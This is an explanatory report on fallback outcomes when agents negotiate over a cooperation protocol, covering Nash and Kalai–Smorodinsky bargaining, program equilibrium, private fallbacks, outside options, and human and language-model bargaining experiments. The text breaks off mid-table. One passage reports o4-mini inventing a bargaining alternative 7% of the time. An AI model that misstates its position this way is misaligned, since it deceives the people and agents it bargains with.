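# Fallback outcomes when negotiation over a cooperation protocol fails

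## Negotiating over a cooperation protocol: the basic concepts

Agents with partly conflicting aims can often do better under a shared rule than by each acting alone. A cooperation protocol is such a rule. It specifies how each participating agent acts, and it binds only if the agents adopt it together. Usually several protocols would work, but they divide the benefits differently, so agents that would all gain from having a protocol may still fail to agree on one. What they do if they fail to agree is their fallback. The fallback also affects negotiations that succeed, because an agent has no reason to accept a deal worth less to it than the fallback it expects.

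Economists have studied this problem since the mid-twentieth century, with wage talks and trade between nations in mind. Software agents now face it too. The Agent2Agent standard (A2A) lets one company's agent delegate to another's and bargain with it, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that both standardize how messages travel but do not ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or fair. Neither is a cooperation protocol in the sense above, because neither fixes what the agents do.

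*CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark that places language-model agents in situations where private and common interests diverge. In one version, the players propose payment contracts and vote on them. In a sample ballot, Player 1's contract charges 6 points to anyone who chooses action A0 and pays 11 to anyone who chooses A1. Player 2's contract pays 5 for A0 and charges 8 for A1. The two contracts create opposite incentives, and a vote may favor one, the other or neither.

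### The base game

The base game is the interaction the agents face if no protocol is in force. It consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each player from every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player values an outcome, and they need not be amounts of money.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). This makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player can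 gain by changing only its own action.

Mutual defection is also a poor result for both players. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes some player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. Cooperation protocols exist to achieve improvements of this kind.

### Protocols that bind

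A promise to cooperate does not change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, so a protocol needs some way to hold the agents to their promises, such as outside enforcement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts over the movement of colored chips on a board, and in some versions the game software then carried out the promised transfers automatically.

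The other is transparency. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other programs before acting. The idea goes back to *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). In its main example, a program compares its own text with the text of the other player's program, cooperates if they match, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, while a player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3. The fallback is what the program does when the texts differ, which here is to defect.

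"Program" covers more than software. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) say that model weights, company bylaws and constitutions could also serve as programs, provided each side can inspect the other's. Language models can read strategic code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the strategies, with comments and telltale class names removed.

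### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

Agents that can make binding agreements still have to decide which one to make. The standard formulation of this question comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which reduces a negotiation to two objects.

The feasible set contains every list of payoffs, one for each agent, that some agreement could produce. Agreements may include lotteries. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives the example of a couple who are torn between the park and the cinema and can agree to toss a coin. Each person values the toss at the average of their values for the two outings. The disagreement point is the list of payoffs that the fallback yields. Kıbrıs stresses that any particular agreement requires everyone's consent, whereas a single agent can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.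 Agreements that leave any agent below its disagreement payoff are therefore ruled out.

Write x1 and x2 for the payoffs of two agents under an agreement, and d1 and d2 for their payoffs at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement, among those that leave neither agent below its disagreement payoff, that maximizes

(x1 − d1)(x2 − d2),

the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

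Kıbrıs applies the formula to a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides are negotiating the tariff rate t, between 0 and 1, that the country will levy on imports from the Union during accession. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks collapse. The product of the payoffs, t(1 − t), is largest at t = 1/2. If the candidate is instead risk averse, it prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average. With a payoff equal to the square root of t, the product is largest at t = 1/3, so the candidate's greater aversion to risk lowers its tariff by a third.

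Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. The outcome should be Pareto efficient. Agents in identical positions should get identical payoffs. Changing the units of one agent's payoffs should not change which agreement is chosen. The product rule meets this condition because doubling the numbers that measure B's payoffs doubles the product for every agreement, which leaves the ranking of agreements the same. Finally, removing agreements that the agents would not have chosen should not change their choice. Only the product rule meets all four conditions. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) takes a second route, modeling the negotiation itself as a game and analyzing how the players would conduct it.

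The fourth condition is contested, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution drops it, equalizing the agents' gains as fractions of the most each could have hoped for. The egalitarian solution instead drops the condition about units, because it maximizes the smaller of the two gains and so has to compare one agent's gain with the other's. Both solutions still measure gains from the disagreement point, so both require knowing the fallback. The fallback is easy to overlook in work on systems of learning agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer has to specify "and usually leaves implicit".

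### Two protocols and three fallbacks

Suppose two agents, A and B, built by different developers, draw on the same pool of computing time every day. They could adopt protocol P, which puts A's jobs first and is worth 7 to A and 3 to B, written (7, 3), or protocol Q, which puts B's jobs first and is worth (3, 7). They could also agree to choose between P and Q by lottery. If the lottery selects P with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3 + 4p and B's is 7 − 4p, so a fair coin gives each of them an expected payoff of 5. P, Q and the lotteries between them are the efficient agreements. Their payoffs always add up to 10, so any gain for one agent is an equal loss for the other.

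The example is stylized, but its structure is common. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) describes two agents with separate routes through a network, who can help each other at either of two points. Each agent prefers a different meeting point, but meeting at either is better for both than traveling alone. A shared lottery over the joint plans is again one way to choose.

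If A and B reach no agreement, what follows depends on which kind of fallback they have.

| Fallback | What A and B do | Payoffs (A, B) | Joint gain from an efficient agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Carry on as they did, or would have done, without any protocol | (3, 1) | 6 |
| Defection | Withdraw all cooperation, whatever the other side does | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Default scheme | Run a procedure they committed to in advance | (2, 4) | 4 |

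The status quo might consist of informal courtesies, such as not flooding the queue at busy hours, that benefit A more than B. Under the defection fallback, those courtesies stop, each agent takes as much capacity as it can, and neither gets useful work done. The default scheme might be a timetable that suits B and that both developers accepted when they first connected their agents.

The coin toss, worth 5 to each agent, is better for both than any of the three fallbacks, but P and Q are not always better for both. If the fallback is the status quo, Q gives A only the 3 it already has. If the fallback is the default scheme, B would veto P, which gives it 3, because it can get 4 by refusing. Nash's formula gives a different lottery for each fallback, worth 6, 5 or 4 to A in the order of the table.

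The term "status quo" can mislead. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) uses it for the payoffs in the absence of any agreement, whatever conduct produces them, so the (0, 0) of mutual defection would also count as a status quo. It is safer to distinguish the disagreement point, which is a list of payoffs, from the status quo fallback, which is one of several courses of action that could produce such a list.

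### How talks fail

Agents may make demands that cannot all be met. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants that have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth (3, 1) to their principals, slot 2 is worth (1, 3), slot 3 is worth (1, 1), and a mismatch is worth nothing. Each principal suspects that the other side's program will ask for its own favorite slot but give way to a program that always insists on its own. Given that belief, the best program to submit is one that always insists. Both principals reason correctly from their mistaken beliefs and submit such programs, so the meeting does not take place.

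B may reject P because it expects more from the fallback or hopes that A will propose something better. Both must agree, so one refusal is enough to block P.

Programs can also fail to recognize each other. Tennenholtz's program tests whether two texts are identical, so two programs written to cooperate would defect against each other if a variable in one were renamed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". Developers who hadn't agreed on the exact text would have little reason to expect their programs to match.

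Negotiations can also fail because the agents miss a deadline. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of language-model agents bargain in unstructured dialogue, 30 times for each of two models, and counted a negotiation as successful if the agents reached a deal before the deadline. The models succeeded about 97% and 93% of the time, or one failure for one model and two for the other. When the agents had to follow a structured bargaining procedure, every negotiation succeeded. The samples are too small to conclude much from the difference, and the bargaining task was easy, but missed deadlines do not look like the usual outcome in simple two-party talks.

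What happens when negotiators miss a deadline depends on the setting. The supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) let a buyer and a seller alternate offers for at most ten rounds and score a failure as zero surplus. Wyse and colleagues allow eight turns for negotiating a contract. If the players don't agree on one, they continue to move and trade chips as usual. This status quo fallback differs from having no interaction at all, which Wyse and colleagues score separately for comparison. On the boards where only the red player can reach its goal unaided, red could score 70 points and blue 0 with no interaction. These scores would be the wrong disagreement point for the contract talks, because blue can still hope to trade if the talks fail.

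### When the status quo is mutual defection

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the status quo fallback and the defection fallback lead to the same outcome. Defecting is each player's best action whatever the other does, so both players would defect without a protocol, and either fallback gives payoffs of (1, 1). Much of the literature starts from this game, which may be why "no agreement" and "mutual defection" are so often treated as the same thing.

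They can differ once the players meet repeatedly with no known last round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Each can sustain it by threatening to answer a defection with defection from then on. Players who have reached such an equilibrium get 3 a round as their status quo, and each would lose 2 a round if they switched to mutual defection after failed talks. The gap between (3, 1) and (0, 0) in the case of A and B is of the same kind. The two also differ when players have an exit option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which either player can opt out, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, since each player would rather leave.

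In other games, the players disagree about the status quo, meaning what would happen without an agreement, and negotiation can fail as a result. Chicken is the usual example. Two players each choose to dare or to swerve, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version in which a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, each gets −9. Agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each on average. But if each player is confident that the other would swerve without an agreement, each expects 5 and turns the coin toss down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that a player has reason to claim such confidence even without having it.

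Besides knowing that P and Q are both options, A and B need to know which of (3, 1), (0, 0) and (2, 4) they would end up with if negotiation failed, and how much of the 10 points each could claim as a result. If B's developer had signed up to the timetable but A's had not, it is unclear whether (2, 4) could serve as a fallback, or whether the agents would first have to agree to treat it as one.

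## How the fallback changes each side's share

Under Nash's solution, A gets 6, 5 or 4 of the 10 points, depending on the fallback. All three numbers come from one formula, which applies whenever the sides' payoffs add up to the same total in every efficient agreement.

### The split formula

Call the constant T. If A receives x1, then B receives T − x1, and the Nash product is

(x1 − d1)(T − x1 − d2).

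The first factor is A's gain over its fallback and the second is B's. However the agents set x1, the two gains add up to T − d1 − d2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each agent gains half of T − d1 − d2. Adding A's own fallback gives

x1 = d1 + (T − d1 − d2)/2 = (T + d1 − d2)/2.

B receives the rest, (T + d2 − d1)/2.

For A and B, T is 10, so a status quo of (3, 1) gives A (10 + 3 − 1)/2 = 6. A lottery that selects P with probability p is worth 3 + 4p to A, so the agents give A 6 by setting p to 3/4. The table shows the same calculation for each fallback and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split.

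| Fallback | Disagreement point | Nash split | Chance of P under Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (3, 1) | (6, 4) | 3/4 | (5.4, 4.6) |
| Defection | (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 1/2 | (5, 5) |
| Default scheme | (2, 4) | (4, 6) | 1/4 | (4.3, 5.7) |

The disagreement payoffs enter the formula only through their difference, d1 − d2. If the status quo applies and A raises its fallback from 3 to 4, its share rises from 6 to 6.5. A would get the same 6.5 if its fallback stayed at 3 and B's fell from 1 to 0. Lowering the other side's fallback therefore helps an agent as much as raising its own by the same amount, which is why an agent might threaten to make failure worse for everyone. If both fallbacks fall by a point, to (2, 0), the split stays at (6, 4).

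An agent can even negotiate a larger share when its own fallback payoff is lower. B would get 1 under the status quo and 0 under mutual defection, but its negotiated share is 4 when the status quo is the fallback and 5 when mutual defection is. Its share rises because changing the fallback to mutual defection lowers A's fallback payoff by three points and B's by only one. If B is sure that the talks will succeed, it should prefer mutual defection as the fallback. If there is a real chance that they will fail, B has to weigh the extra point against the risk of getting nothing.

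The formula holds only until d1 exceeds d2 by 4 points. A's share then stops rising, because no agreement gives A more than the 7 it gets from P. The formula also assumes that the two agents bargain equally well. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of Nash's rule for agents who do not. If A takes a fraction w of the joint gain, its payoff is d1 + w(T − d1 − d2). Raising A's fallback by one point then adds 1 − w to A's payoff, and lowering B's by one point adds w. If A is a strong bargainer with w = 3/4, lowering B's fallback adds three times as much as raising its own.

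### Why the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds differently

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes fractional gains, so it depends on the best payoff each agent can get from an agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback. Kıbrıs calls this the agent's aspiration payoff.

Under the status quo, A could hope for 7, a gain of 4, and B could hope for 7, a gain of 6. Each agent gets the same fraction k of its possible gain, so 3 + 4k and 1 + 6k must add up to 10. This gives k = 0.6 and a split of (5.4, 4.6). A's better fallback still helps it, but less than under Nash's rule, because a higher starting point also reduces A's possible gain.

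Under the default scheme, the split depends on how the aspiration payoff is defined. B would veto any agreement worth less than 4 to it, including P, so A can hope for at most 6, a gain of 4, while B can hope for 7, a gain of 3. The common fraction of these gains is 4/7, which gives a split of about (4.3, 5.7). If A's aspiration had included agreements that B would veto, the split would have been (4.5, 5.5).

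Under this rule, A no longer gains as much from lowering B's fallback as from raising its own. Starting from the status quo, adding one point to A's fallback raises A's share from 5.4 to about 5.9, while taking one point off B's raises it only to about 5.5. This is because a lower fallback gives B more to gain from an agreement, and the rule compensates B for that.

The two rules give different splits here because P and Q cap each agent at 7. If A and B could divide the 10 points in any way, each could get as much as 10 minus the other's fallback. Their largest possible gains would then be equal, and the rules would give the same split. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, describes two siblings who have ten euros to share. A legal dispute would waste seven of them and leave one sibling with two and the other with one. Both rules give 5.5 and 4.5. The rules can also differ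 when one agent is risk averse, even if the fallback is worth nothing to either. In the tariff talks with a risk-averse candidate, the European Union gets two thirds under Nash's rule but only about 62% under Kalai–Smorodinsky, as Garrido-Merchán calculates for the same payoffs.

Esteban and Sákovics think that both rules give the stronger sibling too little. Each sibling can count on what the dispute would bring, so they should first grant the stronger two euros and the weaker one, and negotiate only over the remaining seven. A dispute over seven euros would waste four and again leave two and one, so the siblings can now count on four and two in total. Repeating this step leads to 6.67 and 3.33 euros, in proportion to the fallbacks. The reasoning requires the outcome of the dispute to depend on how much is still at stake. With a fixed disagreement point, as in the case of A and B, it stops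 after the first step.

### Monotonicity, and what private fallbacks do to it

Under all these rules, an agent whose disagreement payoff rises, with everything else unchanged, never ends up with a worse agreement. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) attributes this property, called disagreement point monotonicity, to Thomson (1987). It also connects the property with the advice in the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* to improve one's "BATNA", the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The property is weak, since it allows the agreement to stay the same. For instance, A's share stays at 7 once it reaches the cap, and an outside option may change nothing if the threat to take it isn't credible.

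Everything so far assumes that both agents know d1 and d2. Suppose instead that only A knows whether its fallback is worth 1 or 3, while both know that B's is worth 1. Nash's rule would give A 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. But if A could get 6 by reporting a fallback of 3, it would report 3 in both cases. A would lose nothing by lying, because the talks would succeed and it would never need its fallback. A procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement must therefore offer A the same expected payoff in both cases.

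To show how far this reasoning extends, Van Damme and Lang model two players who know what every agreement is worth to each of them, but know only their own disagreement payoff. Both also know that some agreement, possibly a lottery, would be better for both than disagreement. A mechanism is a procedure that turns the players' reports into an outcome, and it is incentive compatible if neither player can gain by misreporting while the other is honest. Van Damme and Lang ask when an incentive-compatible mechanism that always produces an efficient outcome can give a player more for having a better fallback.

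The fallback cannot affect each side's share if the two disagreement payoffs are statistically independent. The argument just given for A proves this for any number of players and any shape of the set of agreements. Van Damme and Lang prove that correlated fallbacks have no effect either, provided that the efficient payoffs lie on a straight line and that every combination of fallback payoffs has some chance of occurring. They had expected correlation to matter, because if A's fallback tends to be good exactly when B's is bad, B has some reason to believe A when it claims a good one. When the line is curved, correlated fallbacks can matter, though not if one of the players has at most two possible disagreement payoffs.

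In one example, two players must agree on which of them gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. With full information, the standard solutions give the more risk-averse player a better chance of the dollar, because that player values a guaranteed 25 cents more highly relative to a gamble and so has the better fallback. If risk attitudes are private and both players are known to prefer a fair coin toss to disagreement, any efficient procedure that treats them alike must award the dollar by a fair coin toss.

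A and B could make fallbacks affect their shares again by accepting some risk of failure. Suppose that A gets 5 for certain if it reports a fallback of 1. If it reports 3, it gets 6, but the talks break down one time in five. If A's fallback is really worth 1, it gains nothing by lying, since 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 is also 5. If its fallback is worth 3, it expects 5.4 from reporting 3, so it reports honestly. B then expects only 3.4, and together they lose an average of 1.2 of the 10 points. The procedure is also fragile because, as Van Damme and Lang point out, players who can see a better outcome will want to renegotiate. If A expects the talks to resume after a breakdown, it again risks little by lying.

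Agents that can read each other's programs may avoid part of this problem, because they can see a fallback written into the code. But the fallback's value to the agent's principal may still be private.

### How people respond

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested the formula on players who knew both disagreement payoffs. These payoffs varied randomly from round to round, between 5% and 45% of the sum at stake. In one format, the demand game, both players named a demand at the same time and received their disagreement payoffs if the demands totaled more than the sum at stake. In the other, the players exchanged proposals freely until a deadline.

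The formula predicts that a player's payoff rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of their own fallback and falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of their opponent's, for a combined effect of 1. The combined effect was only about 0.4 in the demand game and about 0.6 with free proposals. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff could explain the shortfall, but risk aversion could not.

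In that experiment, an equal split always gave each player more than their fallback. This was not true for some pairs in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), in which 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen bargained over £10. They earned their fallbacks beforehand, at 15 pence for each string of letters they converted into numbers within five minutes, and some got longer strings than others. In 105 of the 440 pairs, one player had a fallback of more than £5 and would have received less from an equal split. The combined effects among pairs that reached agreement were as follows.

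| | Demand game | Free proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One fallback above half | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the 0.87 is statistically compatible with people fully exploiting their fallback. When neither fallback exceeded half, equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% with free proposals, compared with only 5% and 8% when one did. This suggests that people understand their fallbacks well enough, but that the equal split keeps them from fully exploiting those fallbacks. An equal split is also a safe guess at what the other side will demand, which matters most when both sides must choose at once.

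At the 0.68 rate, people in the position of A and B under the status quo would settle near (5.7, 4.3) instead of (6, 4). Anbarci and Feltovich review other experiments that also found a weaker response than predicted. In one by Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), players responded about three quarters as much as predicted. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) had people bargain face to face and often saw equal splits that gave one player much less than their fallback.

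### How language models respond

A fallback sets the least an agent should accept and also affects how the agents divide what is left. A language model might get the minimum right but still get the division wrong.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether twelve open-weight models adjust to a changed fallback in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing. In a variant, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down any offer below 40. Each model played twenty games at each of a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only the one model trained to reason moved its acceptance threshold to the level the new fallback required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved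 theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Bin Tareaf had switched off the optional deliberation mode of some of the other models, so the results may understate what those models can do.

Models did better in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026). Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One of them made the only offer, and a single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. When an offer would have made one group lose points, as 83 did, that group's representative always voted no. The proposers were much worse at anticipating these vetoes. They secured a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, they secured one in 31 of 60.

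*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) varied the alternatives available to the buyer and seller of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models negotiated in six scenarios that gave one or both sides a strong or weak alternative. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1-mini's was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, a strong seller got $226,300 and a weak one $235,000, the opposite of what monotonicity requires. The study changed time pressure along with the alternatives, but both changes should have pushed the price the same way, so time pressure probably doesn't explain the missing response. In the original version of the task, o4-mini also invented an alternative 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people,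 and such claims make private fallbacks hard to use.

These are weak models by late 2026 standards. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in negotiations where each side had a private alternative. But they kept the alternatives fixed within each scenario, so a good score could reflect general skill rather than sensitivity to the fallback.

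The most capable models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The product was worth nothing to anyone else, so the seller's fallback in the price talks was zero. When the buyer could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it almost always offered nothing or the smallest amount possible, and the sale went through every time. This is the weighted formula with all the weight on the buyer, which leaves the seller with only its fallback. Sellers expected this, and none adapted the product. In an earlier experiment with people, the seller adapted it in 41.5% of pairs.

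Yao and colleagues varied what happened if the buyer declined to pay a fixed price of $15,000. Sellers adapted the product in all 288 games where declining ruled out a sale, and in none where the buyer could decline and then name its own price. The study never varied the seller's fallback, so these results do not test the half-point rule.

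## Exit, breakdown and endless delay as different failures

The split formula needs one disagreement point, but talks can fail in several ways, each with its own payoffs. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three. One party may leave, and both then look for the best they can get elsewhere. An outside event, such as a lost connection, may end the talks although both parties wanted to continue. Or the talks may go on forever.

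Suppose A and B carry on as usual while they negotiate, which is worth (3, 1) a day. If their connection fails permanently, each assumes the worst and defects, which is worth (0, 0). A could also give up its access to the shared pool and rent computing time elsewhere, which would be worth 5 to A and 1 to B. With these outcomes as the disagreement point, the split formula gives A 6, 5 or 7 respectively. Which outcome to use depends on what makes the agents want to settle.

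### Alternating offers

Nash's solution leaves out the passage of time. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) describes how economists added it in the 1980s. In the standard model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round, and players are not bound by their earlier offers. Each player values a payoff that arrives one round later at only a fraction δ of the same payoff now. This fraction is the player's discount factor, and it is higher for more patient players.

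If players could commit to a demand, any division would be possible. For example, if one player will certainly refuse less than 8 points out of 10, the other does best to accept 2. In Rubinstein's model, players cannot make such commitments. The solution is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player has an interest in following their plan at every point in the talks, so empty threats have no effect.

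With a pie of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 for both players, the first proposer keeps 5.26 and offers 4.74. The responder accepts because refusing would let it propose in the next round and keep 5.26, which is worth only 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 today. As the rounds get shorter, the pie loses less value between them, so the first proposer's advantage shrinks and the split approaches 5–5.

If the players differ in patience, the more patient one gets more. Let ρ1 and ρ2 be their discount rates, the rates at which a payoff loses value to each player with waiting. When rounds are very short, player 1 gets a share ρ2/(ρ1 + ρ2) of the pie. A player with a rate of 1% a day would get 7.5 of the 10 points when bargaining with a player whose rate is 3%.

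These results depend on the form of the cost of delay. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* also covers players who pay a fixed cost for each round. The player who makes the first offer gets the whole pie if its cost is even slightly lower than the other player's, but only an amount equal to the other player's cost if its own is higher. Software agents that pay for every message may be closer to this case than to steady discounting. If so, a slightly cheaper model would give an agent a large bargaining advantage.

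The outcome also depends on which agreements are possible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium. Similarly, either protocol can be an equilibrium for A and B if they can choose only P or Q and cannot use a lottery. If both expect to end up with P, A refuses Q because 7 a round later is better than 3 now, so B may as well accept P at once. If both expect Q, the same reasoning favors Q. With a short menu of ready-made protocols, the outcome can therefore depend on what the agents expect.

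### Which failure supplies the disagreement point

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the players want to settle because they dislike waiting. In the other, they do not mind waiting, but each refusal carries some risk that the talks will break down. Each version has a single equilibrium, which approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. The disagreement point in that solution consists of the payoffs during the delay in the first version and the payoffs after a breakdown in the second.

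The reason is easiest to see in the version with risk. Suppose two players are dividing 10 points, a breakdown would give them (3, 1), and each refusal has a 10% chance of causing one. By a formula that Osborne (2018) derives in *ECO2030*, a lecture on bargaining, the first player proposes to keep 6.16. This leaves the second with 3.84, the same amount it could expect by refusing, since it would then have a 10% chance of getting 1 and a 90% chance of making its own proposal, worth 4.16. The breakdown payoffs affect the offer because every refusal might lead to them. As the risk per refusal falls toward zero, the division approaches (6, 4), which is also what the split formula gives for a disagreement point of (3, 1).

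The payoff numbers also have to reflect the kind of pressure the sides face. They should measure how much each side dislikes waiting if the pressure comes from delay, and how much it dislikes taking risks if the pressure comes from a possible breakdown. In the tariff talks described earlier, the candidate country got a lower tariff because it was risk averse. That prediction is reasonable if the candidate fears that the talks will collapse, but less so if it only dislikes waiting.

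Both pressures can be present together. For this case, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give the disagreement payoff of player i as

q_i = λb_i / (λ + ρ_i).

Here b_i is what player i gets if an outside event ends the talks, λ (lambda) is the rate at which such events occur, and ρ_i is player i's discount rate. Endless delay is worth zero. The fraction λ/(λ + ρ_i) is the present value of one point that arrives whenever such an event ends the talks, so q_i is what player i could expect if neither side ever gave in.

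The table applies the formula to a pie of 10, breakdown payoffs of (4, 2) and a discount rate of 1% a day for both players.

| Rate of breakdown | Disagreement point | Split |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| 1% a day | (2, 1) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| 9% a day | (3.6, 1.8) | (5.9, 4.1) |
| Risk far outweighs impatience | (4, 2) | (6, 4) |

As the breakdown rate λ rises relative to the discount rates ρ_i, the disagreement point moves from the payoffs of endless delay toward the breakdown payoffs. Each player's weight in the Nash product is 1/(λ + ρ_i), so patience determines bargaining strength when λ is relatively small, and the two sides become almost equally strong when it is large. With discount rates of 1% and 3% and no risk of breakdown, the weights are three to one. A breakdown rate of 9% changes the ratio to 1.2 to one, so a shared risk of breakdown reduces the impatient agent's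 disadvantage.

The same reasoning applies to A and B, who also earn something while they talk. Their disagreement point is a weighted average of their payoffs during the talks, with weight ρ/(λ + ρ), and their payoffs after a breakdown, with weight λ/(λ + ρ). If λ and ρ are equal, the average of (3, 1) and (0, 0) is (1.5, 0.5), and A gets 5.5. For the same reason, a model of wage talks during a strike should start from what the workers and the firm receive while the strike lasts.

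### When an outside option matters

The calculation so far does not include A's option of renting computing time elsewhere. This option differs from a breakdown because it happens only if A chooses it. Economists have often overlooked this difference and used each side's payoff from leaving as its disagreement payoff, especially in models of wage bargaining.

Under the outside option principle, a player's option to leave a negotiation affects the split only if it is worth more than the player would otherwise get, in which case the player gets exactly the option's value. Suppose two equally patient players would split 10 points evenly, but one can leave and take 3 points, which would give the other nothing. The other player can ignore a threat to leave, because leaving would mean giving up 5 points for 3, so the split remains 5–5. If leaving is worth 6 points instead, the threat is believable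 and the other player has to offer 6. There is no need to offer more, because the player with the option can do no better by refusing.

| Value to one player if the talks fail | That player leaves by choice | An outside event ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |

The last column shows what the split formula predicts if it treats the option as a disagreement payoff. As Osborne points out, a better breakdown payoff always raises a player's share, even when it is worth less than the agreement, because the player might receive it after any refusal. The same 3 points therefore add 1.5 to a player's share if the player might be forced to take them, but add nothing if the player would have to choose them. Between A and B, A already gets 6 if delay is the main pressure, so its option of 5 adds nothing. If both players have options worth 6, no agreement is possible.

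The principle assumes that a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. The economist Avner Shaked studied the case where a player can leave right after the other side refuses its own offer, and so can present that offer as final. He found some equilibria in which the other side believes this and others in which it does not, so the theory no longer predicts a single split. Shaked was thinking of markets where traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. An agent that can close a connection as soon as its proposal fails is in a similar position, so a detail of the message format could decide whether an outside option matters. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also found it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different bargaining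 model.

### The outside option experiments

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against the older method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. Players received their outside options at random and could take them only when responding to an offer. The principle predicted the results better than the older method did.

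In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test in Oslo in 2021 and 2022 with more extreme options. In this part of the study, 136 students bargained over a pie of 80 units. Each student had an option worth 20 or 60 units and could take it only when responding to an offer, which left the other player with nothing. The pie and the options shrank by 10% after each round. Some groups received their options at random, while in others the students who did best at a coding task earned the larger ones.

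The table compares the responders' average share of the pie with the equilibrium of the alternating-offers game for these numbers.

| Responder's option | Proposer's option | Predicted share | Random options | Earned options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47.4% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
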